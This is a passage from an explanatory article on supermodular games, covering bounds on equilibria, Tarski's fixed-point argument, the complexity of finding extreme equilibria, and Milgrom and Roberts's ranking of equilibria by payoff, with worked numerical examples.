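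Without continuity, the procedure can converge to a profile that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and lose the square of its distance from a target. A player's target is y/2 + 1/4 if her partner's number y is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The target never falls as y rises, so increasing differences hold, but payoffs jump when y reaches 1/2. Starting from (0,0), both players choose 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. But if both play 1/2, each would rather switch to 1. The only equilibrium is (1,1), and the analyst would have to restart the procedure from (1/2,1/2) to find it.

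When the continuity condition holds, the limit from below is itself an equilibrium, and every equilibrium is at least as high as that limit. The players' lowest equilibrium strategies therefore occur together in one equilibrium, unlike in chicken.

### Randomisation, correlation and mistaken beliefs

The theorem also limits behaviour that isn't a pure equilibrium. Three kinds matter here:

- In a mixed equilibrium, players may randomise, and each player's randomisation is a best reply to the others'.
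- In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player her part of it, and each does best by following the advice.
- A rationalizable strategy is a best reply to some belief about the others, provided that the belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves rationalizable.

A dominated strategy gives a lower payoff than some other strategy against every profile of the other players' strategies, so its expected payoff is also lower, whatever probabilities the player assigns to those profiles. She therefore never plays it in a mixed or correlated equilibrium, and no belief can justify it. The same argument applies to the strategies that become dominated in each later round of elimination. Mixed equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable strategies therefore all lie between the lowest and highest pure equilibria. These bounds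 are the tightest possible because every pure equilibrium is also a mixed and a correlated equilibrium, and its strategies are rationalizable.

The effort game has examples of each. If both partners play 2 and 3 with equal probability, each expects an average effort of 2.5 from the other. Efforts of 2 and 3 then both earn 5, and every other effort earns less, so this is a mixed equilibrium. A mediator who tosses a coin and recommends (2,2) for heads and (4,4) for tails produces a correlated equilibrium. Rationalizable play can also end in a mismatch, where one partner plays 4 because she expects 4 and the other plays 2 because he expects 2. In all these cases, both partners' efforts stay between 2 and 4.

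The bounds are more informative when they are closer together. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the lowest and highest profiles in the whole game may both be equilibria, in which case the bounds exclude nothing. In Yildiz's partnership, every contribution from 0 to 1/216 is rationalizable.

### Tarski's argument

Alfred Tarski's 1955 theorem gives the lowest and highest equilibria without deleting any strategies. Suppose a function maps a complete lattice to itself and never falls as its argument rises. Tarski proved that it has a lowest and a highest fixed point, meaning a point that the function leaves unchanged. To apply the theorem to games, let b(x) be the profile of the players' lowest best replies to a profile x.

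Let D be the set of profiles x for which b(x) ≤ x, so that no player's lowest best reply calls for more than she is already doing. D contains the highest profile in the game. It also contains every equilibrium, because a player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply and so can't be below her lowest one. Let m be the meet of D, which is the highest profile that lies at or below all its members. The proof has three steps:

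1. If x is in D, then m ≤ x, so b(m) ≤ b(x) ≤ x. This makes b(m) no higher than any member of D, and therefore b(m) ≤ m.
2. Applying b to both sides gives b(b(m)) ≤ b(m), so b(m) belongs to D, and therefore m ≤ b(m).
3. Together these give b(m) = m, so m is an equilibrium. It is the lowest one, because D contains all the others.

In the effort game, D consists of (2,2), (3,3), (4,4), (4,5), (5,4) and (5,5), and its lowest member is (2,2). A mirror-image argument with highest best replies gives the highest equilibrium.

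This proof requires only enough continuity to guarantee that lowest best replies exist. In the game with the jump at 1/2, for example, D contains only (1,1), the equilibrium that the step-by-step procedure missed. The only property of payoffs the proof uses is that best replies rise, so it also applies under the weaker conditions that guarantee this. Tarski's theorem also shows that the fixed points form a complete lattice, which is relevant to the equilibria between the extremes.

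But Tarski's argument doesn't cover strategies that are part of no equilibrium, so it gives no bounds on rationalizable play. It also gives no practical way to find m, since the analyst would have to know all of D first. Echenique's *A Short and Constructive Proof of Tarski's Fixed-Point Theorem* gives a constructive alternative, along with a version for functions that can take several values at once.

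### When the two runs meet

If the runs from below and above end at the same profile, that profile is the only equilibrium, even when mixed and correlated equilibria are included. It is also the only profile that survives the deletion of dominated strategies, so the game is dominance solvable and each player has only one rationalizable strategy.

The effort game becomes dominance solvable if the third and fourth units of effort each cost 1 more. The best replies to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are then 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The run from below is still (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), but the run from above is now (5,5), (4,4), (3,3), (2,2). Repeatedly deleting dominated efforts leaves 1 to 4, then 2 and 3, and finally only 2.

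In games without strategic complements, having a single equilibrium doesn't guarantee that deleting dominated strategies will lead to it. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time and tails half the time, but neither heads nor tails dominates the other, so deletion can't begin.

Uniqueness is easier to prove in a symmetric game, in which all players have the same available strategies and swapping players changes nothing. Both runs start with everyone playing the same strategy. All players then have the same lowest and highest best replies, so their strategies still match after every round. The lowest and highest equilibria are therefore symmetric, so a game with only one symmetric equilibrium has no other equilibria.

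Milgrom and Roberts use this shortcut for the arms race in which two countries plan their stocks for many years ahead. In a symmetric equilibrium neither country is ahead. Let B′(0) be the yearly value of one extra unit of advantage when they are level, δ the share of arms that wears out each year, and ρ the weight that a country gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. A unit bought now is worth B′(0) this year, ρ(1 − δ)B′(0) next year, and so on, which adds up to

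B′(0) / (1 − ρ(1 − δ)).

If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, this is about 5.3 times B′(0). Each country buys until its last unit costs that much. Since each further unit in a year costs more than the last, only one level of purchases meets this condition, and it is the same every year. So there is one symmetric equilibrium, and the game is dominance solvable even though a strategy is an infinite sequence of stocks.

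### Price competition

For games that aren't symmetric, Milgrom and Roberts use a "dominant diagonal" condition. It applies to smooth payoffs when each player chooses a single number. For every player n, the sum over all players m, including n herself, of

∂²f_n/∂x_n∂x_m

must be negative. This means that if everyone raised her strategy by the same small amount, player n would gain less from raising hers further. In other words, the effect of her own strategy on her incentive outweighs the combined effects of everyone else's. In the smooth version of the effort game, with payoff x(1 + y) − c(x), the sum is 1 − c″(x), so the condition holds if marginal cost rises by more than 1 per unit of effort.

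If such a game had more than one equilibrium, its lowest and highest equilibria would differ. Suppose all players move gradually from the lowest to the highest, and one player's strategy rises by at least as much as anyone else's. The others' increases strengthen her incentive to do more, but her own increase weakens it by a larger amount because of the dominant-diagonal condition. So the derivative of her payoff with respect to her own strategy is lower at the highest equilibrium than at the lowest.

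But the derivative can't be positive at the lowest equilibrium, where she could do more and chooses not to, or negative at the highest, where she could do less and chooses not to. It therefore can't have fallen from the lowest equilibrium to the highest. This is a contradiction, so the game has only one equilibrium.

The two firms with logit demand satisfy the condition once log profit replaces profit. The derivative of a firm's log profit with respect to its own price p is

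1/(p − c) − rival's market share,

where c is its unit cost. If both firms raise their prices equally, their market shares stay the same and the first term falls, so the sum of second derivatives is negative. In the one equilibrium, firms with a unit cost of 1 each serve half the market. This gives 1/(p − 1) = 1/2, so both charge 3.

If prices can range from 1 to 10, the run from below goes 1, 2.28, 2.67, 2.84, 2.92 and so on towards 3. The run from above goes 10, 8.18, 6.64, 5.41, 4.50 and so on, also towards 3. For demand with constant elasticity of substitution, Milgrom and Roberts first express prices in logarithms, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes in price.

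These conclusions carry over to ordinary profits, because taking logarithms doesn't change which of two prices earns more.

### How long the search takes

Suppose a profile consists of k numbers, each with N possible levels. Every round that changes the profile moves at least one number by at least one level, and no number ever moves back. Each number can move at most N − 1 times, so there are at most k(N − 1) such rounds. The effort game has two numbers with six levels each, so the limit is 10, and the run from below used two. Three firms that each choose a price and an advertising budget from 1,000 levels have 10^18 profiles, but the procedure needs at most 5,994 such rounds.

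With continuous strategies there is no such limit, and it can be hard to know when to stop. Suppose each player's best reply is 0.001 above her partner's choice, up to a maximum of 1. Starting from 0, each round barely changes their choices, although the only equilibrium is (1,1).

Computer scientists usually want a stronger limit on running time than one proportional to N. A price between $0 and $10 million, in whole cents, has about a billion levels, but a computer needs only 30 binary digits to write it down. They call an algorithm fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of the number of digits, and so of k and log N.

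Binary search comes closer to this but may find an equilibrium other than the lowest or highest. In a game with two players who each choose a single number, the analyst picks the middle level for one player, finds the other's best reply, and then finds the first player's best reply to that. If that last reply is higher than the level she picked, there must be an equilibrium in the upper half, and if it is lower, in the lower half. In the effort game, she might try 3 first. The best reply to 3 is 3, so she finds (3,3) at once but learns nothing about (2,2) or (4,4).

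*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou, Rubinstein and Yannakakis) proves that finding the lowest equilibrium is much harder than finding some equilibrium. With two players who each choose one number, finding some equilibrium takes about log N steps. Finding the lowest or highest is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

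Their construction yields a simple game in which player 1 wants to match player 2's level. Player 2 wants to go one level above player 1, except at the top level and at certain special levels, where she wants to match. Neither player's best reply falls when the other's level rises, and there is an equilibrium at each special level and at the top. The top equilibrium is easy to find, but finding the lowest requires knowing whether any level below the top is special. If each level encodes an attempt to satisfy a logical formula, and the special levels are the successful attempts, then finding the lowest equilibrium reveals whether the formula has a solution.

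If the analyst can only ask for best replies to one profile at a time, she may have to try nearly every level, so in the worst case no method finds the lowest equilibrium with far fewer queries than the simple procedure.

### Recent bounds for finding some equilibrium

Etessami and colleagues also show that finding some equilibrium is essentially the same problem as finding some fixed point of a nondecreasing function. Given any such function g on lists of k numbers, they build a two-player game in which player 1 chooses a list x and player 2 chooses a list y. Player 1 wants x to match y, and player 2 wants y to match g(x). The equilibria are exactly the pairs (x, x) for which g(x) = x.

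Researchers measure the difficulty by the number of queries, each of which reveals the function's value at one list. Applying binary search to one number at a time takes about (log N)^k queries. Etessami and colleagues proved that (log N)² queries are necessary when k = 2, and conjectured that the exponent would keep growing with k. Other researchers later found that (log N)² queries are also enough for k = 3. In March 2026, Chen, Li and Yannakakis extended this to k = 4 in *The Mystery Deepens*. With a million levels and four numbers, this reduces the count from about 160,000 queries to about 400, ignoring constant factors.

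These results left open whether an exponent of 2 might be enough for every k. Several papers in October 2026 showed that it isn't. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, proved that the exponent has to grow, but only about as fast as the logarithm of k. Their algorithm uses on the order of

5^k × (log N)^⌈log₂ k⌉

queries for k of at least 3, where the brackets mean rounding up. For k = 64, the exponent is 6, compared with 22 for the March algorithm and 64 for plain binary search. The factor 5^k is enormous at that size, so this is a result about how the count grows with N, not a practical method for such games.

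The same paper proved that (log N)³ queries are necessary when k is 10. Others soon reduced this number. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, proved it for k = 9, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points*, for k = 8, even for quantum computers. Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard*, reached k = 6 for algorithms that don't randomise. For those algorithms, the bounds now are:

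| Numbers in the list (k) | Growth in the number of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | log N |
| 2 to 4 | (log N)² |
| 5 | between (log N)² and (log N)³ |
| 6 to 10 | (log N)³ |

Query bounds don't rule out a faster method that examines a formula or program for the best replies instead of only asking for their values. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (November 2026) gave strong evidence that no such fast method exists in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*. They show how to turn the problem of finding the end of a very long line, when only the neighbours of each point can be looked up, into a search for a fixed point. A fast algorithm for fixed points would then also find the end of the line quickly, which would contradict standard kinds of assumption in cryptography. ChatGPT 6-Astra found a first, very complex version of the construction,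 which Batziou and colleagues simplified and extended.

All these bounds apply to the hardest games of a given size, and a particular game may be much easier to solve. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) analyses a supermodular game in which n agents exchange data. An algorithm for that game settles one agent's choice in each round and finds either the lowest or the highest equilibrium in time at most proportional to n².

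## Ranking the equilibria by payoff

The two runs of best replies find the lowest and highest equilibria but don't compare the players' payoffs in them. Milgrom and Roberts compare these payoffs in their Theorem 7. Suppose a player in a supermodular game benefits from positive externalities, meaning that her payoff does not fall when the others raise their strategies and she keeps hers fixed. By the theorem, if one equilibrium is at least as high as another, she gets at least as much in the higher one. Every equilibrium lies between the lowest and the highest, so if all players benefit from positive externalities, the lowest equilibrium is the worst for each of them and the highest is the best.

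### The proof

The proof compares both equilibria with a strategy profile in which one player uses her strategy from the lower equilibrium and the others use theirs from the higher one.

Let y be the player's strategy in the higher equilibrium and Y the strategies of the others, and let z and Z be the same for the lower equilibrium. Then

f(y, Y) ≥ f(z, Y) ≥ f(z, Z).

The left inequality holds because (y, Y) is an equilibrium, so the player can't gain by switching from y to z. The right one holds because the others do at least as much in Y as in Z, and her strategy is z in both cases.

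In the effort game, a player gets 10 at (4,4). If she alone cut her effort to 2, she would get 8. If her partner then cut his effort to 2 as well, her payoff would fall to 4, which is what she gets in the lowest equilibrium.

The proof doesn't require the lower profile to be an equilibrium, so with positive externalities, an equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any profile below it. In the effort game, neither partner can get more than 10 if both efforts are 4 or less. But a profile above an equilibrium may be worse for some player. The first player gets 4 at (2,2) but only 2 at (4,2).

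The proof doesn't use complementarity either, but complementarity makes positive externalities easier to check.

### Checking a single strategy

An analyst doesn't have to check for positive externalities at every strategy. Theorem 7 only requires that the payoff from a player's lowest strategy does not fall when the others raise theirs. To see why this is enough, write her payoff from any strategy x as

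f(x, others) = f(lowest, others) + [f(x, others) − f(lowest, others)].

The expression in brackets is her gain from switching up to x. Increasing differences imply that this gain does not fall when the others choose higher strategies. If her payoff from the lowest strategy also does not fall, the sum does not fall.

In the effort game, the lowest strategy is 0, which earns 0 whatever the partner does, so the first row of the payoff table is enough for the check. The other rows are consistent with it, since each unit of the partner's effort adds 2 to the payoff of a player who chooses 2 and 5 to the payoff of one who chooses 5. The lowest strategy often means staying out altogether, in which case the player earns the same whatever the others do and the condition holds automatically. According to Milgrom and Roberts, nearly all the applications they cite satisfy the theorem's conditions.

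The shortcut of checking only a player's lowest strategy requires increasing differences, and single crossing is not enough. Suppose a player can choose 0 or 1. When the others raise their strategies, her payoff from 0 rises from 0 to 1, and her payoff from 1 falls from 10 to 5. She prefers 1 in both cases, so single crossing holds, and her lowest strategy passes the check because its payoff rises. But she always plays 1, so she is worse off when the others raise their strategies.

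In price competition, the analyst should check the externality directly, since profits may have increasing differences only after taking logarithms. If a firm keeps its price fixed while its rivals raise theirs, the firm gains customers, so its profit rises at any price above unit cost. If there are several equilibria, all the firms therefore prefer the one with the highest prices. This ranking excludes customers' welfare because customers are not players in the game.

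The check can also be stricter than necessary. Suppose each partner in the effort game lost 1.5 for every unit of the other's effort. An effort of 0 would then fail the check, because its payoff would fall as the partner's effort rose. But the loss doesn't affect best replies, so neither partner would choose an effort below 2 in any equilibrium. The payoff from an effort of 2 would still rise by 0.5 for each unit of the partner's effort, which is enough for the proof. The equilibrium payoffs would be 1, 2 and 4, in the same order as before. So when the lowest strategy fails, it is worth repeating the check at the lowest strategy that survives the deletion of dominated strategies.

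### When the ranking is strict

Theorem 7 allows equilibria to tie in payoff. Suppose two people each decide whether to join a project. Joining costs 1 and returns 1 if the other person also joins, and nothing otherwise. Staying out pays 0. Both joining and both staying out are equilibria, and each person gets 0 in either case.

A player strictly prefers the higher equilibrium if either inequality in the proof is strict:

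- f(y, Y) > f(z, Y) means that she would lose by switching alone to her lower strategy. This is always true if y is her only best reply and differs from z.
- f(z, Y) > f(z, Z) means that she would gain from the others' higher strategies even while keeping to her lower one.

Both are true in the effort game, but neither is true of the project, because a person who switches from joining to staying out loses nothing, and a person who stays out doesn't care what the other does. If joining returned slightly more than 1, the tie would disappear and both people would prefer the equilibrium in which they join.

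### Mixed and correlated equilibria

In mixed and correlated equilibria, where players randomise or follow a mediator's advice, they still choose strategies between the lowest and highest pure equilibria. With positive externalities, their expected payoffs also lie between their payoffs in those two equilibria.

The lower bound holds because a player in a mixed or correlated equilibrium can't gain by ignoring her randomisation or advice and always using her strategy from the lowest equilibrium. If she did this, she would get at least her lowest-equilibrium payoff, because the others never go below their own strategies in that equilibrium. Her expected payoff in the mixed or correlated equilibrium must therefore be at least her lowest-equilibrium payoff.

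For the upper bound, every profile that can occur lies at or below the highest equilibrium. By the proof of Theorem 7, none of these profiles gives the player a higher payoff than that equilibrium does, so her average payoff across them can't be higher either.

In the effort game, these bounds are 4 and 10. Each partner's expected payoff is 5 if both mix equally between efforts 2 and 3, and 7 if a mediator tosses a coin to choose between (2,2) and (4,4).

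The lower bound applies to expected payoffs, not every outcome. When both partners randomise between 2 and 3, one of them sometimes plays 3 against 2 and gets 3.5, less than the 4 she would get in the lowest equilibrium. The bound can also fail when a player has mistaken beliefs. If she plays 4 because she expects her partner to do the same, but her partner plays 2, she gets only 2.

Milgrom and Roberts's bounds on mixed equilibria depend on their continuity condition. Che and colleagues compare best replies directly and don't need payoffs to be continuous in the other players' strategies, so the argument about payoffs in mixed equilibria also works in games with jumps. One such game is the earlier one in which each player's target jumps to 1 when her partner's number reaches 1/2. Successive rounds of deletion leave every number from 1/2 to 1, but (1,1) is the only equilibrium even if players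 may randomise.

### Cooper and John's version for symmetric games

Cooper and John's earlier ranking of symmetric equilibria assumes smooth payoffs. They write V(x, e) for the payoff of a player who chooses x when everyone else chooses e. Let x*(e) be her best reply. As the others raise e and she adjusts her own choice, her payoff changes at the rate

dV(x*(e), e)/de = V₁ × dx*/de + V₂ = V₂,

where V₁ is the derivative with respect to her own choice and V₂ is the derivative with respect to the others' choice. V₁ is zero because she is already doing the best she can, so a small change in her own choice makes no difference to first order. Economists call this the envelope theorem. With positive externalities V₂ is positive, so her payoff rises all the way along her best replies. Each symmetric equilibrium is a point where her best reply equals what the others are doing, so equilibria with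 higher actions pay more. This is their Proposition 4.

The same pattern holds in the effort game, where we can check it without derivatives. A player's best payoffs against efforts of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.5, 2, 4, 6.5, 10 and 14. These payoffs rise with the effort the player faces, and they include the three equilibrium payoffs, so equilibria with higher effort give higher payoffs.

Theorem 7 extends this result to players who differ from one another, to equilibria in which they do different things, and to strategies with several parts. It also covers payoffs without derivatives. John Bryant's model of a group whose output depends on its smallest contribution is one example, and Cooper and John note that their general analysis doesn't directly apply to it. In a simple version with two players, each gets

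2 × the smaller effort − (own effort)²/2.

Every common effort from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium. A player who does more than her partner adds nothing to output, and one who does less loses more output than she saves in effort. Her payoff has a kink where the two efforts are equal, so V₁ doesn't exist there. Theorem 7 still applies, because an effort of 0 earns 0 whatever the partner does. The equilibrium payoffs are 0 at an effort of 0, 1.5 at an effort of 1, and 2 at an effort of 2.

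Vives and Vravosinos point out that all equilibria of a symmetric game are symmetric if each player chooses a single number and increasing differences hold strictly. Suppose Ann chose a higher number than Bob in some equilibrium. They face the same choices by everyone else, but Bob also faces Ann's higher number, while Ann faces Bob's lower one. Strictly increasing differences would then make Bob choose at least as high a number as Ann, which is a contradiction. In such games, any two equilibria are therefore comparable, so the payoff ranking covers them all.

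### Traders searching for partners

The model in which traders search for one another, based on work by Peter Diamond, shows how the ranking works when choices are continuous. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, a trader's payoff is

α × own effort × total effort of the others − C(own effort),

where α measures how easily traders find one another. With N traders and a smooth, convex cost C, a positive common effort e is an equilibrium if α(N − 1)e = C′(e). Substituting this into the payoff gives each trader e × C′(e) − C(e). The derivative of this expression is e × C″(e), which is never negative when C is convex. So equilibria with more search pay at least as much, as the theorem says.

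*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) and *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2010) use a version with many traders. A trader's chance of a match is their own effort a, between 0 and 1, multiplied by an increasing function g of the average effort. An S-shaped g can produce three equilibria.

For a numerical example, take g(e) = 3e² − 2e³, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Suppose that a match is worth 25 and that effort costs 13.5a². A trader's payoff is then 25a × g(e) − 13.5a², and her best reply is 25g(e)/27. Three common efforts are best replies to themselves:

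| Everyone's effort | Chance of a match | Expected value of a match | Cost of effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 39% | 9.72 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 21.87 | 10.935 | 10.935 |

These numbers illustrate the proof of Theorem 7. If one trader cut her effort from 0.9 to 0.6 while the rest stayed at 0.9, her payoff would fall from 10.935 to 9.72. If the rest then also cut their effort to 0.6, her payoff would fall further, to 4.86.

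A trader is better off in the equilibrium at 0.6 than in the one at 0, but for a slightly different reason. Once the others search, she gains by searching too. The externality doesn't contribute to this ranking, because a trader who isn't searching gains nothing when the others search.

### Why the best equilibrium is usually inefficient

The highest equilibrium is the best of the equilibria, but the players can often do better at a profile that is not an equilibrium. In the effort game, both partners prefer (5,5) to the highest equilibrium, (4,4), but each would deviate from (5,5).

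Suppose payoffs are smooth, externalities are strictly positive, and all players' strategies in the highest equilibrium are below their upper limits. Then everyone gains if all players raise their strategies by a small amount. A player's own increase has no first-order effect on her payoff, because she was already at her best reply, but the others' increases have a positive first-order effect.

In the search example, a trader who alone raises her effort from the equilibrium level of 0.9 to 0.91 loses about 0.001. If all the traders do so, each gains about 0.12. If they all raised their efforts to 1, each would get a payoff of 11.5, but each would then want to cut her own effort to about 0.93.

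Cooper and John prove that a symmetric equilibrium is inefficient whenever there are positive or negative externalities at that point. If the externalities are positive, some higher common action locally maximizes the group's payoff.

Strict externalities matter here, although the payoff ranking doesn't require them. In Cooper and John's version of the search model, each trader can produce a good at a random cost and then meets one other trader. They can exchange goods only if both have produced. A trader's strategy is the highest cost she will accept. Suppose the other trader's good is worth 1 to her and the probability that her cost is c or less is 3c² − 2c³, the same S-shaped curve as before. The equilibria are cost limits of 0, 1/2 and 1, with payoffs of 0, about 0.09 and 0.5.

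The highest of these equilibria is efficient. Very few production opportunities cost close to 1, so raising traders' cost limits creates almost no new trading partners as those limits approach 1. Cooper and John note that the externality falls to zero at that point.

The best equilibrium can also be efficient for other reasons:

- The players may already be at their upper limits. If efforts in the effort game stopped at 4, no profile would give either partner more than (4,4).
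- The available steps may be too large. If the fifth unit of effort cost 11 instead of 6.5, each partner would get only 9 at (5,5), and (4,4) would be efficient.
- Payoffs may have a kink. In the simple version of Bryant's model, the best common effort is 2, which is also the highest equilibrium.
- The players may all have the same payoff. Milgrom and Roberts describe a team of managers who each care only about the firm's total profit. The choices that maximise profit are an equilibrium, because no manager can raise profit by changing her own.

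When the best equilibrium is inefficient, letting the players talk beforehand does not necessarily help. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, call an unenforceable agreement coalition-proof if no group can make all its members better off by changing its plans in a way that the members would then stick to. In the effort game, (4,4) is coalition-proof. Both partners would gain by moving to (5,5), but either would then cut her effort back to 4.

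More generally, they prove that an agreement is coalition-proof if every player likes it at least as much as any other agreement that uses only serially undominated strategies. The highest equilibrium of a finite supermodular game with positive externalities is therefore coalition-proof, because every serially undominated profile lies at or below it. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that it is also the only equilibrium that satisfies a stronger form of coalition-proofness. If payoffs instead fall when others choose higher strategies, only the lowest equilibrium satisfies the stronger form.

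### When higher strategies harm the others

If no player's payoff rises when the others do more, the ranking reverses, and the lowest equilibrium is the best for everyone. In the same notation as before,

f(z, Z) ≥ f(y, Z) ≥ f(y, Y).

A player in the lower equilibrium can't gain by switching to her strategy in the higher one, and if the other players then switched too, that could only make her worse off.

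The analyst now has to check the player's highest strategy instead of her lowest. Because of complementarity, increases in the others' actions help a player most, or harm her least, when she plays her highest strategy. If they don't benefit her there, they don't benefit her at any other strategy. Suppose the two players in the effort game are rivals for a promotion, and each loses 6 for every unit of the other's effort. A player who chooses 5 gains 5 from each such unit through the joint work and loses 6 through the rivalry, a net loss of 1. A player who chooses 0 has a net loss of 6. The condition holds, and the equilibrium payoffs fall from −8 to −11.5 to −14 as effort rises.

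An arms race has the same structure. Suppose, in Milgrom and Roberts's one-period version, that two countries can each buy 0, 1 or 2 units of arms at a cost of 3.5 per unit. Their benefits are:

| Arms relative to the opponent | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | −9 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

When the two countries have equal arms, adding a unit gains a country 3 but costs 3.5, and giving one up saves 3.5 but loses 4. Every level of arms is therefore an equilibrium if both countries choose it. Neither country is ahead in any of these equilibria, so they differ only in how much each country spends on arms, which is 0, 3.5 or 7.

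With negative externalities, even the best equilibrium usually involves too much activity. Cooper and John note that the players would all prefer some common action below every symmetric equilibrium. The two rivals for promotion each get −8 in their best equilibrium but would get 0 if neither made any effort. In the arms race, though, the lowest equilibrium is already at the lower limit, so the countries can't improve on it.

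### Players with opposed interests

Theorem 7 also covers games in which some players gain when others raise their strategies and the remaining players lose. The highest equilibrium is then best for the players who gain and worst for those who lose, and the reverse is true of the lowest equilibrium.

This conflict is typical of two-player games that have strategic complements only after the analyst reverses the order of one player's strategies. Reversing player 2's order turns her upward moves into downward ones, which reverses their effect on player 1 but doesn't change how player 1's choices affect her. If each player originally harmed the other by doing more, as in Chicken, player 1 now benefits when player 2 moves up, while player 2 still suffers when player 1 moves up.

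Another is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose an output and the market sets the price. Suppose each firm produces a whole number of units at no cost, and the price is 9 minus total output. There are three pure equilibria:

| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

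If we treat a lower output as a higher strategy for firm 2, the equilibria rise from the top row to the bottom. Firm 1 gains whenever firm 2 produces less, since that leaves firm 1 more of the market, and firm 2 loses whenever firm 1 produces more. The bottom row is therefore the best equilibrium for firm 1 and the worst for firm 2. The example has several equilibria only because outputs are whole numbers. If firms could produce fractions of a unit, only the middle row would remain.

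In a Cournot duopoly, a firm does best in the equilibrium where its own output is highest. In the oil-drilling game, which Milgrom and Roberts adapt from a model by Ken Hendricks and Dan Kovenock, each firm either drills its tract at once or waits to see what the other finds. If both wait, the game ends and both get nothing. But a firm does best when it waits and its neighbour drills at once.

Suppose the oil under each tract is worth 30 or nothing, with equal probability, and is worth the same under both. Drilling costs 10, and a profit made later is worth 10% less. A firm that drills at once expects 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. A firm that waits while its neighbour drills only has to drill if there is oil, so it expects 0.5 × 20 × 0.9 = 9. The expected payoffs are (firm 1's first):

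| | Firm 2 drills at once | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 drills at once | 5, 5 | 5, 9 |
| Firm 1 waits | 9, 5 | 0, 0 |

In each pure equilibrium, one firm drills early and the other waits. If drilling early is the high strategy for firm 2 and the low one for firm 1, the highest equilibrium is the one in which firm 2 drills early and firm 1 waits. This gives firm 1 the better of its two equilibrium payoffs, 9, and firm 2 the worse of its two, 5. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, each firm first receives its own geological report, and its strategy specifies the reports after which it drills early. The best equilibrium for firm 1 is then the one in which firm 2 drills early most often.

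The limits on payoffs in mixed and correlated equilibria apply to each player separately, so each oil firm expects between 5 and 9. If the firms toss a coin to decide who drills, each expects 7. There is also an equilibrium without coordination, in which each firm drills immediately with probability 5/9. Waiting then gives an expected payoff of 9 × 5/9 = 5, the same as drilling, so both firms expect only 5. This is the lowest equilibrium payoff for each firm, although they disagree about which pure equilibrium is worse.

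## Where the payoff ranking fails or is silent

### Externalities that change sign

Theorem 7 covers players who always gain when the others choose higher strategies, and players who always lose. It doesn't cover a player who gains from this at some of her own strategies and loses at others.

Suppose two people each choose between strategies a and b, and we count b as the higher one. Each gets 0.6 if both play a, 0.4 if both play b, and 0 if they choose differently. Switching from a to b lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 if the other plays a and raises it by 0.4 if the other plays b, so increasing differences hold. The lowest equilibrium is (a,a) and the highest is (b,b), but both players prefer the lowest.

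When the other player moves up from a to b, a player who stays at a loses 0.6 and a player who stays at b gains 0.4. The proof for positive externalities assumes that the player at a doesn't lose, and the proof for negative externalities assumes that the player at b doesn't gain, so neither proof applies. The change of sign alone doesn't make the lowest equilibrium better. If the payoff at (b,b) were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the externality would still change sign, but both players would prefer the highest equilibrium.

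The payoff limits for mixed equilibria also fail. If each player plays *a* with probability 0.4, both strategies earn 0.24 on average, so this is an equilibrium. It is worse for both players than either pure equilibrium, so checking only the lowest and highest equilibria would miss the worst one.

This game resembles a choice between two technologies, each more useful when others use it too. Milgrom and Roberts write that in technology adoption games, the equilibrium with the most adopters is best for players whom the old technology served badly and worst for those it served well. Theorem 7 doesn't establish this if both technologies become more useful with more users, because when others switch, people who keep the old one lose and people who have the new one gain. The analyst then has to compare each player's payoffs in the two equilibria directly.

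### Why best replies don't reveal the ranking

Now pay each person 1 more whenever the other plays b:

| | Other plays a | Other plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Play a, no bonus | 0.6 | 0 |
| Play b, no bonus | 0 | 0.4 |
| Play a, with bonus | 0.6 | 1 |
| Play b, with bonus | 0 | 1.4 |

A player can't affect her own bonus, so the best replies and equilibria stay the same. But (b,b) now gives each player 1.4 and (a,a) still gives 0.6, so the ranking has reversed. The externality is now positive at both strategies, and Theorem 7 applies. The mixed equilibrium gives 0.84, between the other two.

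More generally, adding any function of the others' strategies to a player's payoff doesn't change her best responses. *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) shows that this is true for every belief she might have about those strategies, including probabilistic beliefs. So even someone who knew what each player would do under every possible belief couldn't rank (a,a) and (b,b) by payoff.

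The same limit applies to data on how people play. Vives and Vravosinos describe a method, developed by Lazzati and colleagues in 2023, for recovering a player's ranking of her own strategies given what the others do. That ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer the others to choose higher strategies.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) defines a game's "nonstrategic" component as the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the others' strategies. Changing this component can make every pure equilibrium Pareto optimal and every other profile inefficient. In a finite game with a pure equilibrium, this can be done by subtracting from each player's payoff the most she could get against the others' current strategies. Her new payoff is zero if she is playing a best reply and negative otherwise. All players therefore get zero at a pure equilibrium, and at any other profile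 at least one player gets less.

The table applies this change and two others to the effort game. The best replies are the same in every row.

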